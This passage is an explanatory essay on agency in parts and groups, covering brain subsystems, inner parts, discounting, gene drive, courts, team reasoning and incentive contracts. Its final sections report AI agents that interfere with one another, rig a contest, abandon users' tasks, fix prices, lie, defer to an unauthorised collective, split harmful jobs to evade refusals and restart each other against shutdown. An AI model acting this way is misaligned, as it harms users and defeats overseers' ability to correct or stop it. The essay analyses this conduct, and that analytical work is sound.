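3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as hunger or pain, and rates the thought as good or bad.
4. A good thought persists and can control the muscles. A bad one gives way to another thought.
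5. The Steering Subsystem's signals train the predictors and the cortex to do better next time.

Genes can't specify which pattern of activity in a particular person's cortex will mean "sweets". The predictors translate that pattern into a prediction of a sweet taste, and genes can specify how to react to that prediction.

The model also explains a strange experimental result. Rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of horribly salty water, and they came to avoid it. When researchers later made the rats short of salt for the first time, the rats went eagerly to the lever before tasting anything. In Byrnes's account, one learned predictor still rated the lever as bad, while another predicted salt. The Steering Subsystem detected the shortage and overrode the first predictor.

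Byrnes denies that either subsystem is an agent. The Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world and has no plans. The Learning Subsystem can't hold on to a thought that the Steering Subsystem rejects, and would have nothing to aim at without that subsystem's ratings. He compares them to two gears in one machine. Suppose the cortex produces the thought of having surgery to change the Steering Subsystem, and the Steering Subsystem rates the thought as good. Byrnes thinks it would be a misunderstanding to say that the Learning Subsystem has outwitted the Steering Subsystem, because the Steering Subsystem had no aim of preserving itself.

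He seems to be right about the Steering Subsystem. Its rules are mostly fixed for life, so it would pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test only if considered together with the evolution that produced it. The Learning Subsystem is a harder case because, like the actor in an actor-critic system, it would learn to produce different thoughts if the ratings changed. The test might therefore count it as an agent whose utility is a good rating.

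It can feed the Steering Subsystem a misleading thought. For example, an actor who needs to cry can imagine kittens shivering in the rain. A predictor then expects crying, and the tears come. But the actor's wish to perform well also depends on the Steering Subsystem's ratings, so the trick doesn't serve a rival goal, and the agent with plans and a purpose is the whole animal.

A hunger striker may feel like two agents, a body that wants food and a self that wants freedom. Byrnes thinks both desires come from innate drives, and the desire for freedom feels more like the self because it fits how the person wants others to see them.

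### Anxious parts and emotional schemas

Kaj Sotala, a writer on the psychology of rationality, takes the idea of inner agents more literally. He builds on *Internal Family Systems*, a therapy that Richard Schwartz began developing in the 1980s. The therapy describes *exiles*, which carry painful memories; *managers*, which try to prevent anything that would bring those memories back; and *firefighters*, which distract the person when the pain returns anyway. For example, someone whose classmates once laughed at a wrong answer might have a manager that keeps them quiet in meetings and a firefighter that makes them binge on games after a mistake.

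Sotala tries to explain such parts without assuming there are little people in the head. He imagines designing a robot that must survive in a dangerous world. The robot records each near-disaster. Some of its programs watch for similar situations, and others take over in an emergency. A mind built this way can fail to drop a bad habit because some subsystems still predict that dropping it would be dangerous.

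He considers these parts basically the same as *emotional schemas*, which are learned and often wordless beliefs such as "if I speak up, people will humiliate me". A critic replied that a schema is a passive model, like the address book. It matches situations with things that might be good to do or avoid, and other machinery in the brain acts on the result. The critic also thinks that agents make the explanation longer than necessary. Suppose a person has 20 sore subjects and five ways of reacting to them, such as fighting, fleeing or freezing. A separate agent for each combination makes 100 agents, but 20 learned rules and five shared reactions make only 25 items.

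Sotala answered that Internal Family Systems is vague about how the brain implements its parts, so the two views may be compatible. He also doubted that reinforcement explains everything, because he sometimes feels compelled to resume a game the next morning, when he no longer has any pain to escape. The critic replied that something that once relieved pain can become rewarding in itself.

Treating a part as an agent can still be useful. At workshops on rationality, some people who couldn't make themselves work tried assuming that the reluctant part had good reasons, and realised that they hated their jobs. The critic warns that this assumption can also mislead. Someone may avoid thinking about work because it makes them feel guilty about not working, and that avoidance serves no sensible goal.

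Better evidence would be a part that changes its methods when someone blocks them, as the footballer does when the coach starts reviewing the video. Defenders of inner agents describe people who get more done by writing schedules, until the part that fears work makes writing them unpleasant too. But ordinary learning predicts the same thing, because whatever regularly comes before something unpleasant tends to become unpleasant. The evidence would be stronger if people resisted a new productivity trick the first time, before it had ever led to work. Even then, the whole person might have foreseen that the trick would lead to work, and we would still need evidence that the fearful part planned anything itself.

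### Preferences that reverse over time

The psychiatrist George Ainslie found a way to explain inner conflict without separate parts. He argued that people and animals discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*. A common version of the formula is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures impatience.

Suppose a player can go to a party on Friday or rest in order to play well on Sunday. The party is worth 60, the match is worth 100, and k is 1 per day.

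| Day | Value of the party | Value of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday before | 60/6 = 10 | 100/8 = 12.5 |
| Wednesday | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Thursday | 60/2 = 30 | 100/4 = 25 |
| Friday | 60/1 = 60 | 100/3 = 33.3 |

Until Wednesday, the player intends to rest, but then they change their mind, although nobody has offered them anything new. This wouldn't happen if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage. At 20% a day, the match would be worth 64 on Friday and the party 60, and the match would have been ahead by the same proportion all week.

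Ainslie calls the opposing tendencies *interests*. The interest in the match is stronger early in the week, so it can act first, for instance by having the player promise a teammate a lift on Friday night. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or wait for more. They nearly always pecked. When he added an earlier key that removed the temptation, three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked it, and they didn't when it left the temptation in place.

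People can also adopt a rule. If the player decides on Thursday and expects to make the same choice four weeks in a row, the parties are worth 60/2 + 60/9 + 60/16 + 60/23 = 43.0 and the matches are worth 100/4 + 100/11 + 100/18 + 100/25 = 43.6. The matches win only narrowly, so a player who makes one exception and stops trusting the rule will go to the party.

The causal test might treat Sunday's player and Friday's player as two agents because they rank the same outcomes differently, but they are not two parts of the brain. A single rule for valuing rewards can produce this conflict in one person, so someone who feels torn doesn't have to assume that a hidden subagent is responsible.

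### Genes that break the fair rule

Genes can have conflicting interests even though they have no beliefs and make no plans. An animal has two copies of most of its genes, and each copy normally has a 50% chance of reaching any one offspring. At those odds, a gene that harms its carriers tends to disappear. Some harmful genes spread anyway because they get into more than half of the offspring. This is called *segregation distortion*.

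In house mice, a stretch of chromosome 17 called the *t haplotype* does this. A male with one copy of it often passes it to more than 90% of his offspring. In fruit flies, males with one copy of a similar set of genes, *Segregation Distorter*, often pass it to 95% or more. The mouse version works in three steps:

1. As sperm develop, several genes in the t haplotype produce proteins that disrupt swimming. Bridges between the developing cells let these proteins spread to all the sperm.
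2. Another gene in the t haplotype produces a protein that corrects the fault, but this protein stays in the sperm that carry the gene.
3. The sperm with the t haplotype swim normally and the others swim badly, so the t haplotype reaches most of the eggs.

Many versions of the t haplotype kill embryos that inherit two copies. Suppose males pass it on 90% of the time, females pass it on 50% of the time, and two-thirds of adults carry one copy. Then 60% of successful sperm and a third of eggs carry it, so 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% of embryos get two copies and die. Two-thirds of the survivors carry one copy, as their parents did, so the t haplotype can persist at this level indefinitely while killing a fifth of all embryos. At fair odds it would die out. (In the wild it is rarer than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that females often mate with several males, and males that carry it have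 fewer good sperm to compete with.)

Other genes share the harm but not always the benefit. If both parents carry one copy of the t haplotype, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of their embryos die. Now suppose the father also carries a suppressor, a gene on another chromosome that restores the odds of passing on t to 50%. Then 25% of the embryos die, so 75 in every 100 survive instead of 55. He passes the suppressor to half of the embryos either way, but more of them now survive, so selection favours the suppressor.

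Genes right beside the t haplotype usually travel with it, so selection can instead favour variants of them that strengthen the distortion. Both the t haplotype and *Segregation Distorter* include flipped stretches of chromosome, which help keep the cooperating genes together. Fruit flies also have suppressors on other chromosomes, and some have a version of the targeted DNA that the distorter doesn't affect. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority combines against any member whose self-interest harms the rest.

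A successful suppressor can hide the conflict. Some populations of the fly *Drosophila simulans* carry distorters that would make males father mostly daughters, but suppressors keep the numbers of sons and daughters about equal. The distortion reappears when researchers breed flies without the suppressors.

"It wants to get into the next generation" is a useful description of a distorter by Dennett's standard because it predicts which genes will help the distorter and which will suppress it, even though no gene represents the next generation or anything else. Unlike a footballer, who can respond to the coach's camera by the next match, a distorter doesn't plan, and it can't respond to a suppressor until a suitable mutation happens to arise and spread.

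To judge whether such a part is dangerous, it is therefore more useful to ask what makes it persist or spread, and whether that still depends on the whole doing well, than to look for a plan inside it. This also suggests a remedy, which is to remove the part's advantage without changing its aims. The suppressor does this to the t haplotype, which stays in place but can then spread only if it helps the mice that carry it.

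## Members of teams and organisations

Judges, footballers and employees are plainly agents, so nobody needs to look for a plan or a target in them to establish that. It is less clear whether a court, a team or a company is also an agent, or whether calling it one is just shorthand for describing its members. Membership may also change what the members try to do.

### A court that contradicts its judges

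The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents, meaning that they have beliefs and aims and act on them. A group can do this if it has a procedure for forming views and people who act on those views. List and Pettit use the *discursive dilemma* to answer the objection that a group's view is simply what most of its members think. The dilemma generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed in courts.

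Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a client damages. By law, the builder owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the work didn't meet its terms.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the work fall short? | Does the builder owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

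Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Three judges can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways, and 6 of these produce this result. In a very large court whose members answered at random, it would happen about a quarter of the time.

A court has to give reasons that later courts will rely on, so it has to resolve the contradiction. If it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, the builder pays, although two of the three judges think the builder owes nothing. If it votes only on the conclusion, the builder doesn't pay, but the court can't explain why, because a majority rejects each of the possible reasons. It could also require unanimity, like the committees whose members each have a veto, but then it would have no view on any of the three questions.

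In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet three conditions and always give a group a complete and consistent set of views. The conditions are that the rule accepts any combination of consistent opinions, treats all members alike, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. To be consistent and have a view on everything, a group must therefore give up one of these conditions. The usual way is to let its answers to some questions depend on its answers to others.

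The group can even end up with a view that none of its members holds. In one of Pettit's examples, workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. They agree that they should do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. If each of three workers doubts a different point, every point passes by two votes to one. The group is then committed to giving up the pay rise, even though all three workers are against it.

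Looking at such a group's earlier decisions may therefore be a better way to predict its next one than asking its members what they think of it. By Dennett's standard, that is a reason to treat the group as having beliefs, but it doesn't show that the group has aims. A court that only answers the questions people bring to it isn't obviously trying to achieve anything, whereas a company that drops a product when customers stop buying it adapts to the effects of its actions.

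An individualist can accept all of this and still deny that there is an extra agent. The verdict follows from how each judge answered the premises and which rule the court uses. The judges chose to follow that rule, and they write the ruling. List and Pettit agree that the members' opinions and the procedure together determine what the group thinks, but they reply that many different combinations of opinions can produce the same verdict. Someone who followed only the individuals would therefore miss a pattern, as Dennett's Martians did with the stockbroker. How far the two sides still disagree depends on whether a real and useful pattern is enough for agency, as Dennett thinks it is.

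The individualist's better argument is that members may not answer honestly. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge B cares mainly about sparing the builder. B can say that the contract was invalid. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and the builder doesn't pay. To predict this verdict, we need to know what B wants, and the court's past rulings may not help. Voting on the conclusion alone would remove B's reason to lie, but the court would then have no collective reasons for its verdict. So a procedure that gives a group coherent views of its own can also let members manipulate the group's decisions.

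### Asking what "we" should do

Members don't always try to get their own way. In the earlier example, two forwards get 1 each if they both attack on the left, 2 each if they both attack on the right, and nothing if they split up. Game theorists call this game *Hi-Lo*. A forward who thinks the other will go right with probability p expects 2p from going right and 1 − p from going left, so right is better if p is more than 1/3. But p depends on what the other forward expects the first to do, which depends on what the first expects of the other, and so on. Standard game theory implies only that each should match the other, so both going left is also a solution, although almost anyone can see that going right is the sensible choice.

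Michael Bacharach, in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), and the economist Robert Sugden, partly in work with the philosopher Natalie Gold, explain the sensible choice by *team reasoning*. A player who reasons this way asks "what should we do?" and works out the answer in three steps:

1. List the combinations of actions open to the team.
2. Find the combination that is best for the team.
3. Do one's own part in it.

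Both forwards go right, and neither has to guess what the other is thinking. This is different from becoming less selfish. If each forward cared about their combined score, the two good outcomes would be worth 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, but each would still have to guess which way the other would go.

A simpler explanation could also account for why people go right. A forward who expects the other to choose at random gets 1 on average by going right and 0.5 by going left, and a forward who expects a teammate like that should go right too. Each player reaches the correct answer, but only by assuming that the other hasn't thought the problem through, or that the other assumes this of someone else. Team reasoning works even between players who know they are both thinking clearly.

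In Hi-Lo, what is best for the team is also best for each player. Suppose instead that each forward can run back to defend or stay forward and rest. If both run, they get 3 each, and if both rest, they get 1 each. If only one runs, the runner gets 0 and the other gets 4. Resting is better for each of them whatever the other does. But if the team's utility is the sum of the two players' payoffs, it is 6 when both run, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does, so a player who asks what "we" should do will run.

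That player still prefers 4 to 3, and may act on that preference next week, when the club offers a new contract and the player asks "What should I do?" instead of "What should we do?" Bacharach thought that which question comes to mind depends partly on how the situation presents itself. Sugden put more weight on trust, since a player has little reason to do their part in a plan unless they can expect the others to do theirs, and a forward who runs back alone gets 0. On either account, one member can act on two utility functions at different times.

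### Paying for results

Economists usually model an organisation without assuming that its members think as a team. In the *principal–agent* model, a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as an employee, to act on its behalf but can't observe everything the agent does. The employee cares about pay and effort, and the contract doesn't change that. It has to make the job worth taking and make the employee's best option the one the employer wants.

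Suppose a company employs someone to answer customers' questions for eight hours a day. Answering one properly takes an hour and is worth 50 to the company. Pasting in a standard reply takes 15 minutes and is worth nothing. The company can easily count how many questions the employee closes, so it pays a bonus of 5 for each.

| What the employee does | Questions closed | Bonus | Value to the company before the bonus |
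|---|---|---|---|
| Solves problems | 8 | 40 | 400 |
| Pastes replies | 32 | 160 | 0 |

An employee who cares only about the bonus will paste replies. The company could check a random share q of the closed questions and deduct 15 for each one it finds unsolved. Pasting would then earn 4 × (5 − 15q) an hour on average, while solving problems would still earn 5, so solving pays better once the company checks more than a quarter of the questions. The employee then does what the company wants, but still cares only about the bonus and will go back to pasting if the checks stop.

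Employers can't always check an employee's work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out in 1991 that when part of a job is hard to measure, a large bonus for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. The employer may do better to pay a flat wage. But a flat wage gives the employee no financial reason to solve problems, so it works only if the employee came to the job willing to do decent work.

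A member who reasons as part of the team needs less checking, but may have a different team in mind. For example, an employee who identifies with the support department could help it hide its mistakes from the rest of the company.

### AI systems that delegate to other AI systems

One AI agent can now divide up a task and give the pieces to others. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. (The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.) Anthropic's researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. One agent, the lead, was instructed to split the problem into parts and assign them. The other 999, the helpers, were instructed to expect work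 from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear.

A helper's goal was therefore a subgoal, given to it as text. The helper worked on a separate virtual machine with no internet access. It could use Lean and its mathematical library, a shared store of finished proofs, and a shared database where agents claimed tasks and left notes. So it could learn a good deal about the rest of the project, but only what the others had written down.

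The team finished in 28.7 hours. Its proof was a seventh as long as the one that Anthropic had published in September, which took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. This was an unusually safe task to delegate, because Lean wouldn't accept the equivalent of a standard reply as a proof, and the researchers had fixed the 60 statements and their definitions, so the team couldn't substitute easier ones. As a precaution, the researchers also had a classifier examine every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor review what the agents had done. We can't tell from this run how the helpers would have behaved without the classifier and monitor.

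Most of the problems Martin reports were organisational and could arise even among agents with the same goals. In early attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with a shared graph of statements, from which the agents could work out what to prove next. Later, when researchers put 100 agents on one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that more than half of the runs had to stop or restart.

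Agents with the same aim can also reason badly together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5, the best-performing model, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Some members never mentioned what only they knew, or didn't press the point once the others seemed to agree.

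Copies of one model also tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. This similarity would help greatly in Hi-Lo, where two copies would almost certainly choose the same option, but it is a handicap when copies need to do different things. Agents that shared a job queue all tried to get in first by sending requests constantly. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

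Copies can act as one without a common goal. Anthropic had several agents sell the same product, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list and matched one another's prices to the penny. The sellers would have looked like a single agent to a customer, though no contract bound them.

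How much a helper can see also affects what it can refuse. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses hackers who had one AI agent break a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces for others to carry out. A helper that would refuse the whole job may still do its piece, because nothing in the piece reveals its purpose. The group can then complete a job that the helper would have refused to do alone.

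### The assigned task and the model's own dispositions

An AI helper brings tendencies from its training to whatever task it receives, much as an employee brings a character to a job. One way to separate the effects of the task from those of the tendencies is to change one at a time. If the same model behaves differently under new instructions, the difference comes from the task, whereas differences between models given the same instructions come from their tendencies.

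In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told three copies of the same model to convert a program into another programming language, but gave each copy a different language. They didn't tell the copies about one another, or instruct them to fight or make peace. The copies had the same training, so the conflict between them came entirely from their instructions. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work. How the conflict ended depended on the model. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one copy locking out the others or never settled.

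Users would not always want a truce. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest to decide which language performed best. One copy looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour its own language, a method Judge B would have recognised, and it won. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set. They did what good members of a group do when a fair-looking procedure goes against them, but their users had never joined that group.

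Assigned roles can matter little. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, it told some groups only to work together, gave others specific roles, and gave the rest a chief executive. The games were poor in all three cases, and the instructions made little difference to how the agents cooperated. The choice of model mattered much more. Agents running the older models changed the same files, then abandoned much of the work when their changes clashed. Agents running most of the newer models avoided clashes by making few changes to one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of what they started.

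Training can create such dispositions, and changing the training can remove them. Anderson recounts that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. Removing the suspected cause in this way is better evidence of where a disposition came from than observing the finished model.

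A helper's most important disposition may be its readiness to take on other agents' goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents dropped their own tasks to serve the aims of an unauthorised collective, while others refused to join. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents did much to make them defer in this way. A helper that accepts any goal from another agent is convenient for the lead agent, but vulnerable to messages from anyone else. Team reasoning has the same weakness, because it doesn't settle which team a member should reason for.

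Anderson offers two ways to understand such a group. Contact with the others may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself be an agent with worse aims than its members. One could try to tell these apart by removing an agent from the group, with its record of the conversation intact, and checking whether it still behaves badly alone. If it does, the contact has changed that agent. If it stops, its behaviour depended on the group, though the cause could still be ordinary encouragement rather than a separate agent's goal.

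List and Pettit's workers make it more plausible that a group can have its own aims, since they were committed to a plan that all of them opposed. Anderson cites a similar result, that agents can each be *corrigible* (willing to accept correction or shutdown) and yet form a group that isn't. For example, suppose that every agent stops when told to, but also restarts any other agent that has stopped. Someone who switches them off one at a time will never finish, even though every agent obeys.

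Developers are likely to train agents in larger teams, and how they divide the reward will affect what the members learn to want. If each agent's reward depends on how much it seems to have contributed, Anderson expects some to claim credit for others' work, or to disguise their own so that nobody else can build on it. The support worker's bonus created a similar incentive, but training could turn the response into a habit. The employee who pasted replies might stop after moving to a job with a flat wage, but a model that had learned to hide its work could keep hiding it even in teams where nobody measured individual contributions.
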